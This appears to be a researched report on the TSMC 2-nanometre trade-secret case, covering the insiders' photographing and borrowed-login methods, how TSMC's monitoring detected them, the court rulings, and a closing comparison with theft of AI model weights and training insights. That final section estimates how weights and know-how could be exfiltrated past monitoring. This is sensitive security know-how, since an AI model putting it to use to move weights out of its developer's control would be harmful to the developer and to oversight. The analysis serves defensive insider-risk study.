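# The TSMC 2-nanometre trade-secret case and insider risk at frontier AI developers

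## What did the engineers take, and how were they caught?

On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC engineers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). The ruling made final their prison terms of ten and six years for leaking the chipmaker's manufacturing secrets. Two other engineers had already accepted shorter terms. The Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, the Japanese equipment maker whose machines the secrets could improve, had already accepted a suspended fine.

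### Chips, nodes and etching machines

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes chips that other companies design. Its key customers include Nvidia and Apple, according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. TSMC sells them access to its latest process node, a generation of chip-manufacturing technology. Each node is a sequence of many hundreds of steps that turns a blank silicon wafer into working circuits. Names such as "2-nanometre" are labels for a generation, and no part of the chip need measure two nanometres.

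Many of those steps are etches, in which a machine removes material from the wafer in a pattern, usually with a reactive gas or plasma. The machine has to stop at the right depth without damaging the material beneath. Tokyo Electron makes etching machines, as well as machines that coat and clean wafers, and competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025, *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat*).

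A machine that did well at one node may not be chosen for the next, because the shapes and tolerances change. TSMC's 2-nanometre process is its first to build transistors from stacked sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped around each sheet, which requires cuts that earlier nodes did not need. The supplier therefore has to qualify its machine again. The chipmaker runs test wafers through it, measures depth, profile, evenness and defects, and then repeats the tests under conditions close to mass production before placing an order. The order is large because a factory needs many copies of the machine for each step. The supplier also tends to keep the business, because chipmakers are reluctant to change a step that works when any change can lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function.

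A supplier in this contest ordinarily knows only what its customer chooses to tell it. Tokyo Electron's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, has said that the company sees its customers' ten-year technology roadmaps, as Mochizuki and Wu report, but a supplier would not ordinarily see the customer's own test results. TechNode's *TSMC 2nm leak case solved* (2025) describes the stolen data as coming from mass-production tests of etching machines, and the photographed documents as containing key process parameters. With such figures, a supplier's engineers could see where their etcher fell short and adjust it before the next trial, instead of guessing and waiting. Results for a rival's machine would be even more useful, though no published account reports that the files contained any. The indictment, as Taipei Times (2026) summarises it, alleged that Tokyo Electron reproduced the material and used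 it to review and improve its etchers for a 2-nanometre bid.

The people who supplied the data were insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors or suppliers who use legitimate access, or trust earned through it, to take or damage something. They took trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. TSMC described such steps in an unrelated prosecution over a much older process, telling the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), that it strictly controls remote connections from work computers to its servers and has employees sign confidentiality contracts. AI developers have trade secrets too, and they also guard model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

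### Three routes out of the company

The central figure, Chen Li-ming, worked at TSMC for eight years before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, according to the court reporter 吳 (2026), in *快訊／台積電4內鬼最終局！主謀陳力銘判囚10年...陳韋傑關6年*. He had been a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 factory, so he knew what kind of data the company kept and who could open it. He no longer had access himself, but he had friends who did.

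The first dated session took place in August 2023. Domino Theory, drawing on a summary of facts released by the court, places it in an external meeting room, presumably one for visitors, at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, opened a file on the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screen with his phone. Neither had to break into anything, because Wu had access to the file and Chen, who worked in marketing for a supplier, had ordinary reasons to be in the building. No file left TSMC's network, so a system that monitors for large downloads or odd email attachments would have had nothing to detect.

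Ko Yi-ping, also at TSMC, did much the same from home. In May 2025 he logged in remotely from his laptop and opened a file of company secrets, which Chen Li-ming photographed there. Unlike the Hsinchu session, this one used a remote connection, which leaves its own record, and took place where no colleague could walk past.

Chen Wei-chieh, whom no report describes as a relative of Chen Li-ming, used a different method. He was a TSMC employee but had no rights to the database he wanted. From May 2024 to June 2025 he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account and password, photographed confidential material and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming, according to a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The published accounts leave open whether the colleague lent him the login for some innocent purpose or never knew he was using it. TSMC had rightly restricted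 access to the database, but one colleague's password let him get around the restriction for about a year, and the logs would have shown the colleague's name instead of his.

*TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that the court counted five offences by Chen Li-ming: four sessions of photographing and one receipt of files from Chen Wei-chieh. Press accounts of the court's summary date only two of the four sessions. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a repost of other media, adds a third helper, a man surnamed Liao, and places the meetings in restaurants or private homes. Liao might account for one of the undated sessions. However, this version deserves little weight, because nobody of that name is among those convicted and the court's summary places at least one meeting inside TSMC's building.

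### What the pictures showed

The material from Wu Ping-chun and Ko was test data for the 2-nanometre process. Experts found that fourteen of the photographs contained national core key technology, according to *台積電內鬼工程師最終判決出爐！主謀陳力銘10年定讞* (張, 2026), a report on the final ruling. National core key technology is technology on a Taiwanese government list whose secrets receive extra protection under the National Security Act. The total number of photographs may be higher, because fourteen excludes any that fell outside the list. 凤凰网 gives a roughly consistent figure of more than ten documents. Reports of the verdict don't give a count for what Chen Wei-chieh sent over about thirteen months, which may well have been more.

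The material Chen Wei-chieh copied was probably also the more sensitive. The court said that the secrets belonged to "the confidential information of the 14-angstrom process", in Domino Theory's translation. Fourteen angstroms is 1.4 nanometres, and TSMC calls the process A14, the generation after 2-nanometre. TSMC has scheduled its release for 2028, to judge by a Taipei Times item on the company's roadmap, so Chen began copying about four years before that. Information that early could matter more to a supplier than the 2-nanometre data, because the supplier would still have time to redesign a machine.

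Several reports make the material sound obsolete. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) described the charges as concerning "14-nanometer (14nm) technology secrets". A 14-nanometre process would date from the mid-2010s, and it would be odd for anyone to risk prison for it. The mistake probably comes from the government list, where item 19 covers "IC manufacturing technology for sub-14nm processes" and the related key gases, chemicals and equipment technology, as Bruyas sets out. This legal threshold covers everything more advanced than 14 nanometres, including both the 2-nanometre and A14 data, so the phrase doesn't identify which node a particular file describes. In coverage of the case, "14" can therefore mean the future A14 process, an old 14-nanometre process that nobody is known to have copied, the legal threshold, or sometimes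 the number of photographs.

### The Rapidus claim

Some early press coverage told a more dramatic story, in which hundreds of photographs reached Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan. A connection was easy to suspect because Rapidus was trying to build what TSMC had just built, and its founding chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, had earlier run Tokyo Electron. There was also little information to limit speculation. When the reporters Mochizuki and Wu wrote on 8 August 2025, prosecutors had disclosed few details and had not said who they thought was behind the six people arrested. Mochizuki and Wu asked whether the affair was tied to Japan's ambitions for a domestic chip industry, but did not offer an answer.

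Neither the charges nor the judgment, as reported in the press, supports the story. The August 2025 indictment described a supplier's employee who wanted to sell etchers to TSMC. According to Bruyas, TSMC itself told the court that the secrets had gone to no third party beyond Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent. That is fairly strong evidence, because TSMC was the victim and had every reason to complain if a would-be competitor held its process data. It isn't conclusive, because by then TSMC had settled with Tokyo Electron, and Chen Li-ming had deleted chat messages that might have shown where else the pictures went. 吳 writes of photographing in large quantities, so "hundreds" may not be far off as a total, but the reported findings include neither that figure nor any delivery to Rapidus.

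### How TSMC noticed

TSMC's internal monitoring picked up "abnormal access" to confidential files by the engineers, prosecutors said in the account that Bruyas gives. The company made its own inquiries and filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Investigators searched premises and questioned people from 25 to 28 July, and prosecutors then obtained court approval to hold Chen Li-ming, Wu Ping-chun and Ko incommunicado, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) relates. (Taipei Times dates the detentions from September, which is when the trial court's own detention order for Chen Li-ming began.)

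Set against the dates of the copying, the complaint came late for two of the routes and quickly for one.

| Route | First dated copying | Time until the complaint of 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Ping-chun: work laptop in a TSMC meeting room | August 2023 | 22 to 23 months |
| Chen Wei-chieh: a colleague's password | May 2024 | 13 to 14 months |
| Ko Yi-ping: remote login from home | May 2025 | 5 to 10 weeks |

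These intervals slightly overstate the delay for Wu Ping-chun and Ko, because TSMC must have noticed something before it complained. They probably understate it for Chen Wei-chieh, who was not among the three whom prosecutors detained in July. After his own arrest, Chen Li-ming named him, as 張 reports, and prosecutors charged him only in January 2026, some twenty months after he started. TSMC's logs may already have contained signs of his involvement, but on the public record, a confession rather than the monitoring exposed the password route.

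The logs later served as evidence. On 27 March 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), ruled that both Chens should stay in custody. The evidence it listed against Chen Wei-chieh included TSMC's records of employee accounts and of its monitoring system, chat messages, paper printouts of email attachments and screenshots of the photographs. According to the ruling, after the affair broke he contacted Chen Li-ming, learned that the others were under investigation, and promptly replaced his phone and work computer. The court had the scrapping record for the laptop and the change of serial number for the phone. The authorities held Chen Li-ming incommunicado from late July, so the contact presumably came in the days or weeks before, when TSMC's inquiry was still meant to be quiet. Nobody had yet identified Chen Wei-chieh, so he had time to get rid of the devices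 he had used.

TSMC has said little in public about the alert. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Update* (2025) relays a statement that the defendants broke the company's rules on data transmission and confidentiality, but the statement does not indicate how TSMC detected the breach. In their accounts, prosecutors and the court do not explain what counted as abnormal, whether it was the number of files, the hour, the type of document, or the place from which someone connected. They also do not give a date for the first alert or say whether earlier ones went unread. Ko logged in remotely from his home only weeks before the complaint, so that session may have set off the inquiry, which would then have worked backwards to Wu Ping-chun, but nobody has confirmed this. The system can only have registered the opening of files, since software on a laptop does not normally detect a phone pointed at the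 screen.

### Why Chen Li-ming did it

The court found that Chen Li-ming, who worked in marketing at Tokyo Electron, wanted mainly to "improve his personal work performance", Judge Chang Ming-huang said, according to a story carried by WOKV. An etcher that passed TSMC's tests would have counted as his success. The reported findings mention no foreign government and no buyer other than his employer. His personal motive partly explains a theft that puzzled people in the chip industry when the news broke. Atsushi Osanai, a professor at Waseda University, told Mochizuki and Wu that it was hard to imagine Tokyo Electron risking its most important customer.

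It is less clear why Wu Ping-chun and Ko agreed. Bruyas noted on the day of the verdict that details of the defendants' intentions were not available. Reports of the case mention old friendships but not payment, and Wu Ping-chun was a younger schoolmate of Chen Li-ming's. Wu Ping-chun and Ko may have felt they were doing a favour for a former colleague at a trusted supplier, which seemed far less serious than espionage.

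## What did the courts decide, and under which law?

Prosecutors charged the conduct as a national security offence, though Wu Ping-chun and Ko may have seen it as a favour. The provisions they used had not yet produced a conviction. Taiwan's original trade secrets law of 1996 let owners sue but created no criminal offences. The legislature added prison terms in 2013. On 20 May 2022, it amended the National Security Act to protect national core key technologies, according to the law firm Lee and Li.

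The new offences took effect only on 5 December 2023, according to *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (Chang Chung-hsin, 2026), an assessment of the TSMC cases by a law lecturer who once supervised trade-secret matters at Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office. The government first had to publish its list of protected technologies, which had 22 entries (Chung, *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*).

### What the National Security Act adds

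A technology must pass two tests to be listed under Article 3 of the National Security Act. First, its outflow to a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force abroad must threaten major damage to national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. Second, it must either need control for reasons of defence, international agreements or critical infrastructure, or be able to give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry. TSMC's newest nodes easily pass the second test on industrial grounds.

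Even when a technology is on the list, a conviction requires that the stolen information also be a trade secret in the ordinary sense. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun complained that having to prove both would make convictions much harder, and that she preferred South Korea's law, which protects a core technology as such. In the TSMC case, the prosecution proved both. Its evidence included a written reply from the Ministry of Economic Affairs about the technology's status. Chang thought the remaining question was whether TSMC had taken reasonable steps to keep its data secret, and pointed to press reports that the company limited access to people who needed it and logged what each of them opened.

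Chang describes the resulting system as two laws with four levels of offence. The penalties below come from the Act and the Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text of the *Trade Secrets Act* (2020).

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Prison term | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act, Article 13-1 | Theft or misuse of a trade secret, for illicit gain or to harm its owner | Up to 5 years | NT$1–10 million |
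| Trade Secrets Act, Article 13-2 | The same, with intent to use the secret outside Taiwan | 1–10 years | NT$3–50 million |
| National Security Act, Article 8(2) | Theft or misuse of a core-technology secret, with intent to use it outside Taiwan | 3–10 years | NT$5–50 million |
| National Security Act, Article 8(1), "economic espionage" | Theft or misuse of a core-technology secret on behalf of a foreign state, a hostile force or a body that either controls | 5–12 years | NT$5–100 million |

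The 2022 amendment raised the minimum sentence from one year to three for someone who intends to use a trade secret abroad, but left the maximum at ten. A judge could therefore have given Chen Li-ming ten years under the older law. The amendment affects minor participants more, because they now face at least three years unless they qualify for a reduction.

Prosecutors charged the overseas-use offence, which depends on intent, so they did not have to prove that anyone in Japan had used the data. They did not charge anyone with economic espionage. Tokyo Electron is a private company, and nobody alleged that Japan's government controlled it or had sent Chen Li-ming.

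That offence fits an employee of a Taiwanese subsidiary who wanted to sell machines to a factory in Taiwan, probably because the subsidiary sells and supports equipment that its parent develops in Japan. Anyone collecting TSMC's test results to improve the etchers would expect engineers in Japan to work with them. The statute has no exemption for friendly countries and depends on where the thief means the secret to be used, so having a local employer is no defence. Prosecutors alleged that the first three defendants intended to use the technology overseas, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron in TSMC secrets theft case* (2025), but press reports of the judgment do not explain how the court established that intent.

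Chen Wei-chieh may have been contesting this point. He admitted copying the secrets and sending them to Chen Li-ming but "flatly denied" any National Security Act offence, in the words of the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's March 2026 detention order. Chang notes that lawmakers had Chinese theft in mind throughout, whereas the two big TSMC disputes of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

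### Three rounds of charges

On 27 August 2025 prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming, Wu Ping-chun and Ko. They charged the overseas-use offence under the National Security Act together with both Trade Secrets Act offences. Timing probably explains part of this combination. Domino Theory dates the meeting-room session to August 2023, about four months before the new provisions took effect, and criminal law does not ordinarily apply retroactively.

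Chang's account of this indictment also confirms that the third helper, Liao, existed, though Liao appears only in the 凤凰网 repost and not in the verdict. Citing the prosecutors' press release, Chang reports that Liao was a TSMC employee who supplied material to Chen Li-ming, and that prosecutors closed Liao's case because they found no intent to use the material abroad. That left only the basic trade-secret offence, which prosecutors can pursue only if the victim complains, and TSMC had not complained. Chang infers that TSMC held back because Liao had helped the investigation.

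Prosecutors brought a second round of charges on 2 December 2025, accusing Tokyo Electron Taiwan of four counts of failing to prevent its employee's offences. They charged the subsidiary, although some reports named its Japanese parent as the defendant. While checking whether the company had done enough to prevent the offences, investigators found more TSMC secrets in its cloud storage. Chen Li-ming confessed when they confronted him with the evidence, and identified Chen Wei-chieh.

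Prosecutors filed a third set of charges on 5 January 2026 against both Chens, Tokyo Electron Taiwan and Lu Yi-yin, an employee of the company whom Bruyas describes as an executive. Lu had deleted image files after learning that TSMC had discovered the copying. Focus Taiwan reported that the company was also charged with destroying evidence, while Chang reported that prosecutors again accused it of poor supervision. Chang's account is more plausible because it follows the prosecutors' press release and matches the provision on company fines.

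The trial closed on 26 March and the court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026. The figures for what prosecutors sought come from Taipei Times and Focus Taiwan.

| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Court imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 14 years, plus 7 years on the January charges | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | 8 years 8 months | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | 7 years | 2 years |
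| Lu Yi-yin | 1 year | 10 months, suspended for 3 years |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$120 million, plus NT$25 million on the January charges | NT$150 million, suspended for 3 years on conditions |

### Why the sentences differ

Chen Li-ming received the longest term because he committed five separate offences, Bruyas reports. His ten years are presumably a combined term, since Taiwanese courts merge sentences for several offences instead of adding them up. He also got some credit for naming Chen Wei-chieh. Under the National Security Act, a court may reduce the sentence of a defendant who confesses during the investigation and at every stage of trial. If the confession also leads to another offender, the court must reduce the sentence or waive punishment. But in March the court noted that Chen Li-ming had changed his story and played down details.

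Wu Ping-chun and Ko did better. Wu received about a third of the sentence prosecutors had asked for, and Ko slightly less than a third. Both confessed during the investigation and at trial, and both obtained written forgiveness from TSMC. Ko's cooperation may have mattered more than is clear from these fractions. His only dated session took place in May 2025, when the three-year minimum already applied, so if the court convicted him of the overseas-use offence, it could sentence him to two years only by granting a reduction. The reports do not explain why Wu got a year more than Ko.

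Chen Wei-chieh's six years look harsh beside those terms. He had not organised anything, and prosecutors accused him of working with one person. But he admitted only what the court called "objective facts", TSMC had not forgiven him, and his pictures concerned A14, which the court considered critical to TSMC's global lead. His sentence also served as a warning against fighting the charge, whether or not the judges intended it. Lu, by contrast, was still denying wrongdoing in January but confessed before trial, and the court suspended the sentence on condition that Lu pay NT$1 million to the treasury and attend six sessions of legal education.

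TSMC's forgiveness helped two engineers, and its decision not to file a complaint spared Liao altogether. Chang writes that industry groups had long wanted victims to be able to decide whether to file a complaint for every trade-secret offence, because a company could then let minor participants go in return for evidence against the organiser. The government refused, citing the national interest. Where core technology and use abroad were involved, TSMC could recommend leniency but could not stop the prosecution.

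Both Chens appealed, even though Chen Li-ming had confessed. In its July ruling, the Supreme Court found no error in the lower court's facts or law, Focus Taiwan reported. The appeal took about three months, partly because the Act sends these cases to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court for their first trial, so there is no intermediate appeal. Lu's appeal was still pending at the end of July.

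### What Tokyo Electron Taiwan had to answer for

Both laws allow a court to fine a company when an employee commits one of these offences in the course of work. Prosecutors do not have to show that managers took part or knew. The company avoids the fine only if it did its utmost to prevent the offence. According to Chang, prosecutors had no positive evidence that Tokyo Electron Taiwan took part in the theft, so they could pursue the company only under this rule. They argued that it had general rules and warnings for staff but could not show specific preventive measures.

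A separate judgment gives a better idea of what courts expect. According to TIPLO (2026), a Taiwanese patent and law office, the Hsinchu District Court fined the chip-services company Integrated Service Technology NT$5 million in June 2025 over an engineer who had brought another firm's secrets from a previous job on a USB stick. The court dismissed the engineer's signed confidentiality pledge as a formality, because the company did not restrict USB storage on work laptops and had not trained the engineer on other firms' secrets. The engineer had also given an internal presentation in which the other firm's name and the word "Confidential" appeared repeatedly, and nobody had asked where the slides came from. A supplier that hires from its customers therefore has to check its own files for their documents.

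The files in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage weakened the company's position under this standard. They included chipmaking technology under item 19 of the government list, and Chen Li-ming had uploaded at least some of them. They had moved from one employee's phone into company systems, where a check might have found them. Their presence there does not show that the company exploited them, and in December prosecutors did not accuse it of doing so.

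Accounts differ slightly on how the files came to light. Prosecutors said their investigation had discovered them. According to Bruyas, the court credited Lu with telling the company after he noticed that the deleted files had somehow reappeared, and credited the company with then informing investigators. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different files or different stages. The court also gave the company credit for cooperating, for settling with TSMC together with its parent, and for starting to introduce preventive measures. The company had also replaced its chairman, president and vice-president in December 2025, after visits by the parent's executives to TSMC had apparently failed to end the dispute.

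The fine of NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) was slightly more than the NT$145 million that prosecutors had sought in total. The court suspended it for three years, provided that the company paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. The suspension therefore saved the company no money, but it sent two-thirds of the sum to TSMC. The amount is small for a group with annual sales well above US$10 billion, and the risk of losing TSMC's orders must have mattered far more.

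Tokyo Electron's main public defence was that it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties, and TSMC agreed. This addresses the rumours about Rapidus but not the charge, which concerned what happened inside Tokyo Electron. After the verdict, the parent company added that neither it nor the subsidiary had been involved as an organisation, and that it took the finding of inadequate supervision "with the utmost seriousness". The company probably didn't appeal, since no published account mentions an appeal by it, and Focus Taiwan's July report covers each of the individuals' appeals but only restates the company's penalty.

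### Do heavy sentences deter?

In a separate TSMC case, prosecutors indicted four former employees on 20 July 2026 for allegedly stealing core technology, intending to transfer it to China (Charlene Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One was a former deputy manager accused of copying 21 confidential documents. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to China's military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

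But that indictment came only twelve weeks after the April verdict, and prosecutors first had to work through a wider espionage investigation. The alleged copying was therefore very probably over before the court sentenced Chen Li-ming. Unless some of it took place after 27 April, the case is not evidence of whether his sentence deters such copying.

The dispute over Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC senior vice-president, is at an even earlier stage. Lo retired in July 2025 at the age of 75 and joined Intel in October. According to Chang, Lo told TSMC's general counsel at his exit interview that he was going to an academic institution. Press reports alleged that he had taken dozens of boxes of notes on the 2-nanometre process. TSMC also complained that, after it moved him to an advisory post in March 2024, he kept asking research staff for meetings and material on future processes. It sued him in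 November 2025, and prosecutors searched his homes. Intel rejected the allegations.

Lo took the Intel job after the August indictments made headlines, but changing employer isn't theft, and as of January 2026 no court had found that he took or passed on any secret. Chang considers TSMC's claim under his non-compete agreement stronger than its trade-secret claim. He also suggests that, if Lo brought the technology to Intel for use there, the economic-espionage offence might apply because the American government owns about 10% of the company. That argument seems weak, since the Act requires a foreign state to have founded or effectively control the organisation, and a 10% stake is well short of control.

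TSMC has used a court order to stop such a move before, without a prison sentence. A former research director left in 2009, waited out a two-year non-compete period and joined Samsung. TSMC persuaded the courts that he could hardly avoid using what he knew, and they barred him from working there until the end of 2015. Chang calls it the only Taiwanese case of its kind. An order like this can protect a secret while it is still valuable, but only if the company knows about the move.

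The Tokyo Electron case itself provides better evidence on deterrence. Chen Wei-chieh began copying in May 2024, five months after the new offences took effect, and Ko opened his files to be photographed a year later. The threat of three to ten years in prison didn't stop either of them. They may not have known about it or thought of a familiar supplier as foreign. More likely, they didn't expect anyone to notice. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

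The convictions could change behaviour, because engineers in Hsinchu now know of colleagues who went to prison, but it will take time to find out. The first known copying session in this case went unreported for nearly two years, so a scheme that began the day after the verdict might not surface until 2028. The reductions for confessing make the punishment lighter, but one of them helped prosecutors find Chen Wei-chieh.

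## Would AI secrets leak in the same way?

Few people writing about AI security have cited the TSMC case, and they draw little from it. KaiChieh Hsu, who hears espionage cases at the Taipei District Court, made the clearest comparison in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2026). He discussed the leak alongside the indictment of a Google engineer, arguing that democratic legal systems often move too slowly and that the law works poorly when the stolen asset is an algorithm or a "model-weight bundle".

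The TSMC case is a poor example of the law moving slowly. Prosecutors had suspects in custody about three weeks after the company complained, and the Supreme Court made the longest sentences final just over a year after the complaint. Most of the delay came earlier, while the copying went unnoticed. Hsu also does not explain why a file of weights would fail the ordinary test for a trade secret. The file would seem to pass easily if the developer guards it and sells access to the model. Hsu's proposal for a 24-hour international network to preserve evidence addresses a real weakness, because both Chens got rid of evidence. However, neither had to cross a border to do so.

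Other mentions of the case are less substantial. The title of a note by the law firm Marks Gray, *How Will Sensitive AI Tech Be Handled?* (2026), presents the case as a possible preview for AI, but the text is about chips and supplier liability and does not discuss model weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on hidden backdoors in AI models, takes its examples of insider theft from Google and Yahoo. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues and published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how AI research secrets leak. It appeared after the April verdict but does not mention TSMC. There is therefore no developed version of the comparison to assess, but the facts of the case allow a fairly direct test of it.

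### Weights and insights

Model weights and "algorithmic secrets" are different kinds of secret, and an AI developer has to protect both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew this distinction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

A model's weights are one large file, and a thief who copies it can use the model at once, without doing any research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the thief could also strip out the model's safeguards and pass the result on.

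RAND calls the other kind algorithmic insights, which it defines as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way of cleaning training data, a method of adjusting a model after its main training, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Insights matter because they substitute for hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of insights has almost the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

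Weights and insights overlap a little, since someone who holds the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. But the same insight, such as a training recipe, may exist in code, in a design document, on a slide for managers and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and each copy can be stolen in a different way.

RAND's report uses six properties to describe an insight. The first four affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. The report does not apply these properties to chips, but they fit the material taken from TSMC well.

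| Property | What it asks | The TSMC material |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | How much information is there to copy? | Little enough to photograph from a screen |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Wu Ping-chun and Ko could open their files; Chen Wei-chieh needed a colleague's login |
| Medium and location | Does it exist as code, documents, slides or memory? | Company files that staff could open on a laptop, in Ko's case at home |
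| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Hardly; a supplier ordinarily knows what TSMC tells it |
| Transferability | Does it work on other systems? | Probably only on machines for similar steps |
| Shelf life | How long until it is outdated or someone else finds it? | For A14, possibly until the process arrives in 2028 |

RAND's researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how complicated it is, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, rests on a compact idea, and participants in their study thought that an insight of that sort could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

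That study drew on a literature search and on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. The experts judged how feasible each attack method would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the strongest intelligence agencies, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or needlessly strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

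The results are informed opinion, not a count of incidents. The panel was also weighted heavily towards security specialists, and the report lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. Security specialists should be good judges of how thieves work, but they are perhaps less reliable on how much a particular research idea is worth or how many colleagues need to know it.

The workshop's participants consistently named human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people, as their highest concern. A former employee getting secrets from old friends, as happened at TSMC, is close to what they had in mind. They cannot have been thinking of this case, because the workshop took place before the leak became public, in the same month that Ko opened a file at home for Chen Li-ming to photograph. That timing makes the findings more useful for this comparison.

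### What fits in a photograph?

The largest difference between the two assets is size. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. To photograph it, someone would have to display it as text. Hexadecimal notation writes each byte as two characters, so the file would be two trillion characters long. If each photograph captured 5,000 legible characters, copying the model would take 400 million photographs, or almost 13 years at one per second without a break.

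These assumptions are rough. Storing the model at half a byte per parameter would cut the time to a little over six years. A program that drew the data as a dense pattern of dots might fit a hundred times as much into each picture as text does, which would cut the original 13 years to about 46 days. Video would be faster. But anyone who can run such a program on a machine that holds the weights probably has easier ways to copy them. Nobody could copy the weights as Chen Li-ming copied TSMC's secrets, by photographing whatever a friend had opened.

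A short training recipe, by contrast, may fit in one photograph. RAND's example of a large insight is a custom training pipeline, the software that prepares the data and runs the training, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 30,000 lines would need 240 photographs, which would take 40 minutes at one every ten seconds. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC employees reportedly stole 2nm trade secrets to share with Rapidus* gave an unconfirmed figure of hundreds of photographs for the TSMC case, which could be enough to copy a whole pipeline.

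Photographing screens is therefore a threat to algorithmic insights but hardly to weights. RAND's catalogue of 44 attack methods supports this. Most come from an earlier RAND study of weights, but the researchers added six specifically for insights, including former employees and "shoulder surfing", which means looking at someone's screen. They cite a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. Chen Li-ming had an easier task because the people at the keyboard were helping him.

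Weights can be taken through other channels. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit network connection could move it in a little over two hours. RAND's list of ways to steal weights already included misused passwords, so Chen Wei-chieh's method is relevant to both assets. If a colleague's login had opened the server that held a model, he could have copied the weights without a camera, but a monitoring system could detect the transfer of such a large file far more easily than the opening of a document.

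Some AI insights may be easier to take than anything Chen Li-ming collected. He needed a camera because test results and process parameters contain too many exact figures to remember reliably. A researcher who understands why a training method works can take it with them without copying anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that former employees may not even realise that what they know is a company secret.

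The law also gives secrets much less protection when people carry them in memory. Contracts and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information, but they do not stop expertise and general methods from spreading as researchers change jobs, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Taiwanese court had logs and pictures. If Wu Ping-chun had instead told Chen Li-ming in person which settings worked best, prosecutors would have had little evidence unless Wu or Chen confessed.

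### Is stolen know-how any use to the thief?

One objection to the concern about photographs is that a thief may be unable to use them, because advanced technology also depends on skills and equipment that no picture can convey. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, made a version of this argument in June 2025, when he told shareholders that making 2-nanometre chips was so complex that not even a hundred people could steal the technology. The Record's *Taiwan’s TSMC fires engineers over suspected theft of semiconductor secrets*, which reports the remark, adds that the knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers and that production needs proprietary equipment.

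Wei was probably right about the process as a whole. Nobody could build a 2-nanometre factory from the photographs the court described, which is another reason to doubt that they would have helped a new chipmaker such as Rapidus much. But TSMC filed its complaint within weeks of this speech, and Chen Wei-chieh's copying continued until that same month.

Tokyo Electron wanted to sell etching machines rather than make chips, and it already had the engineers and factories to build the machines. Mochizuki and Wu point out that it supplies Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC. It lacked knowledge of how machines performed in TSMC's tests, and a small part of TSMC's know-how could fill that gap.

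For an equipment maker, the valuable part of the leak was information about how equipment performed. Some early attempts to play the leak down overlooked this. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Advanced 2nm Chip Technology Leak Wasn’t Serious, Say Insiders* (2025) cited industry insiders who believed that the employees had no access to sensitive research and were probably discussing equipment performance. These insiders also spoke months before prosecutors charged Chen Wei-chieh over the A14 material.

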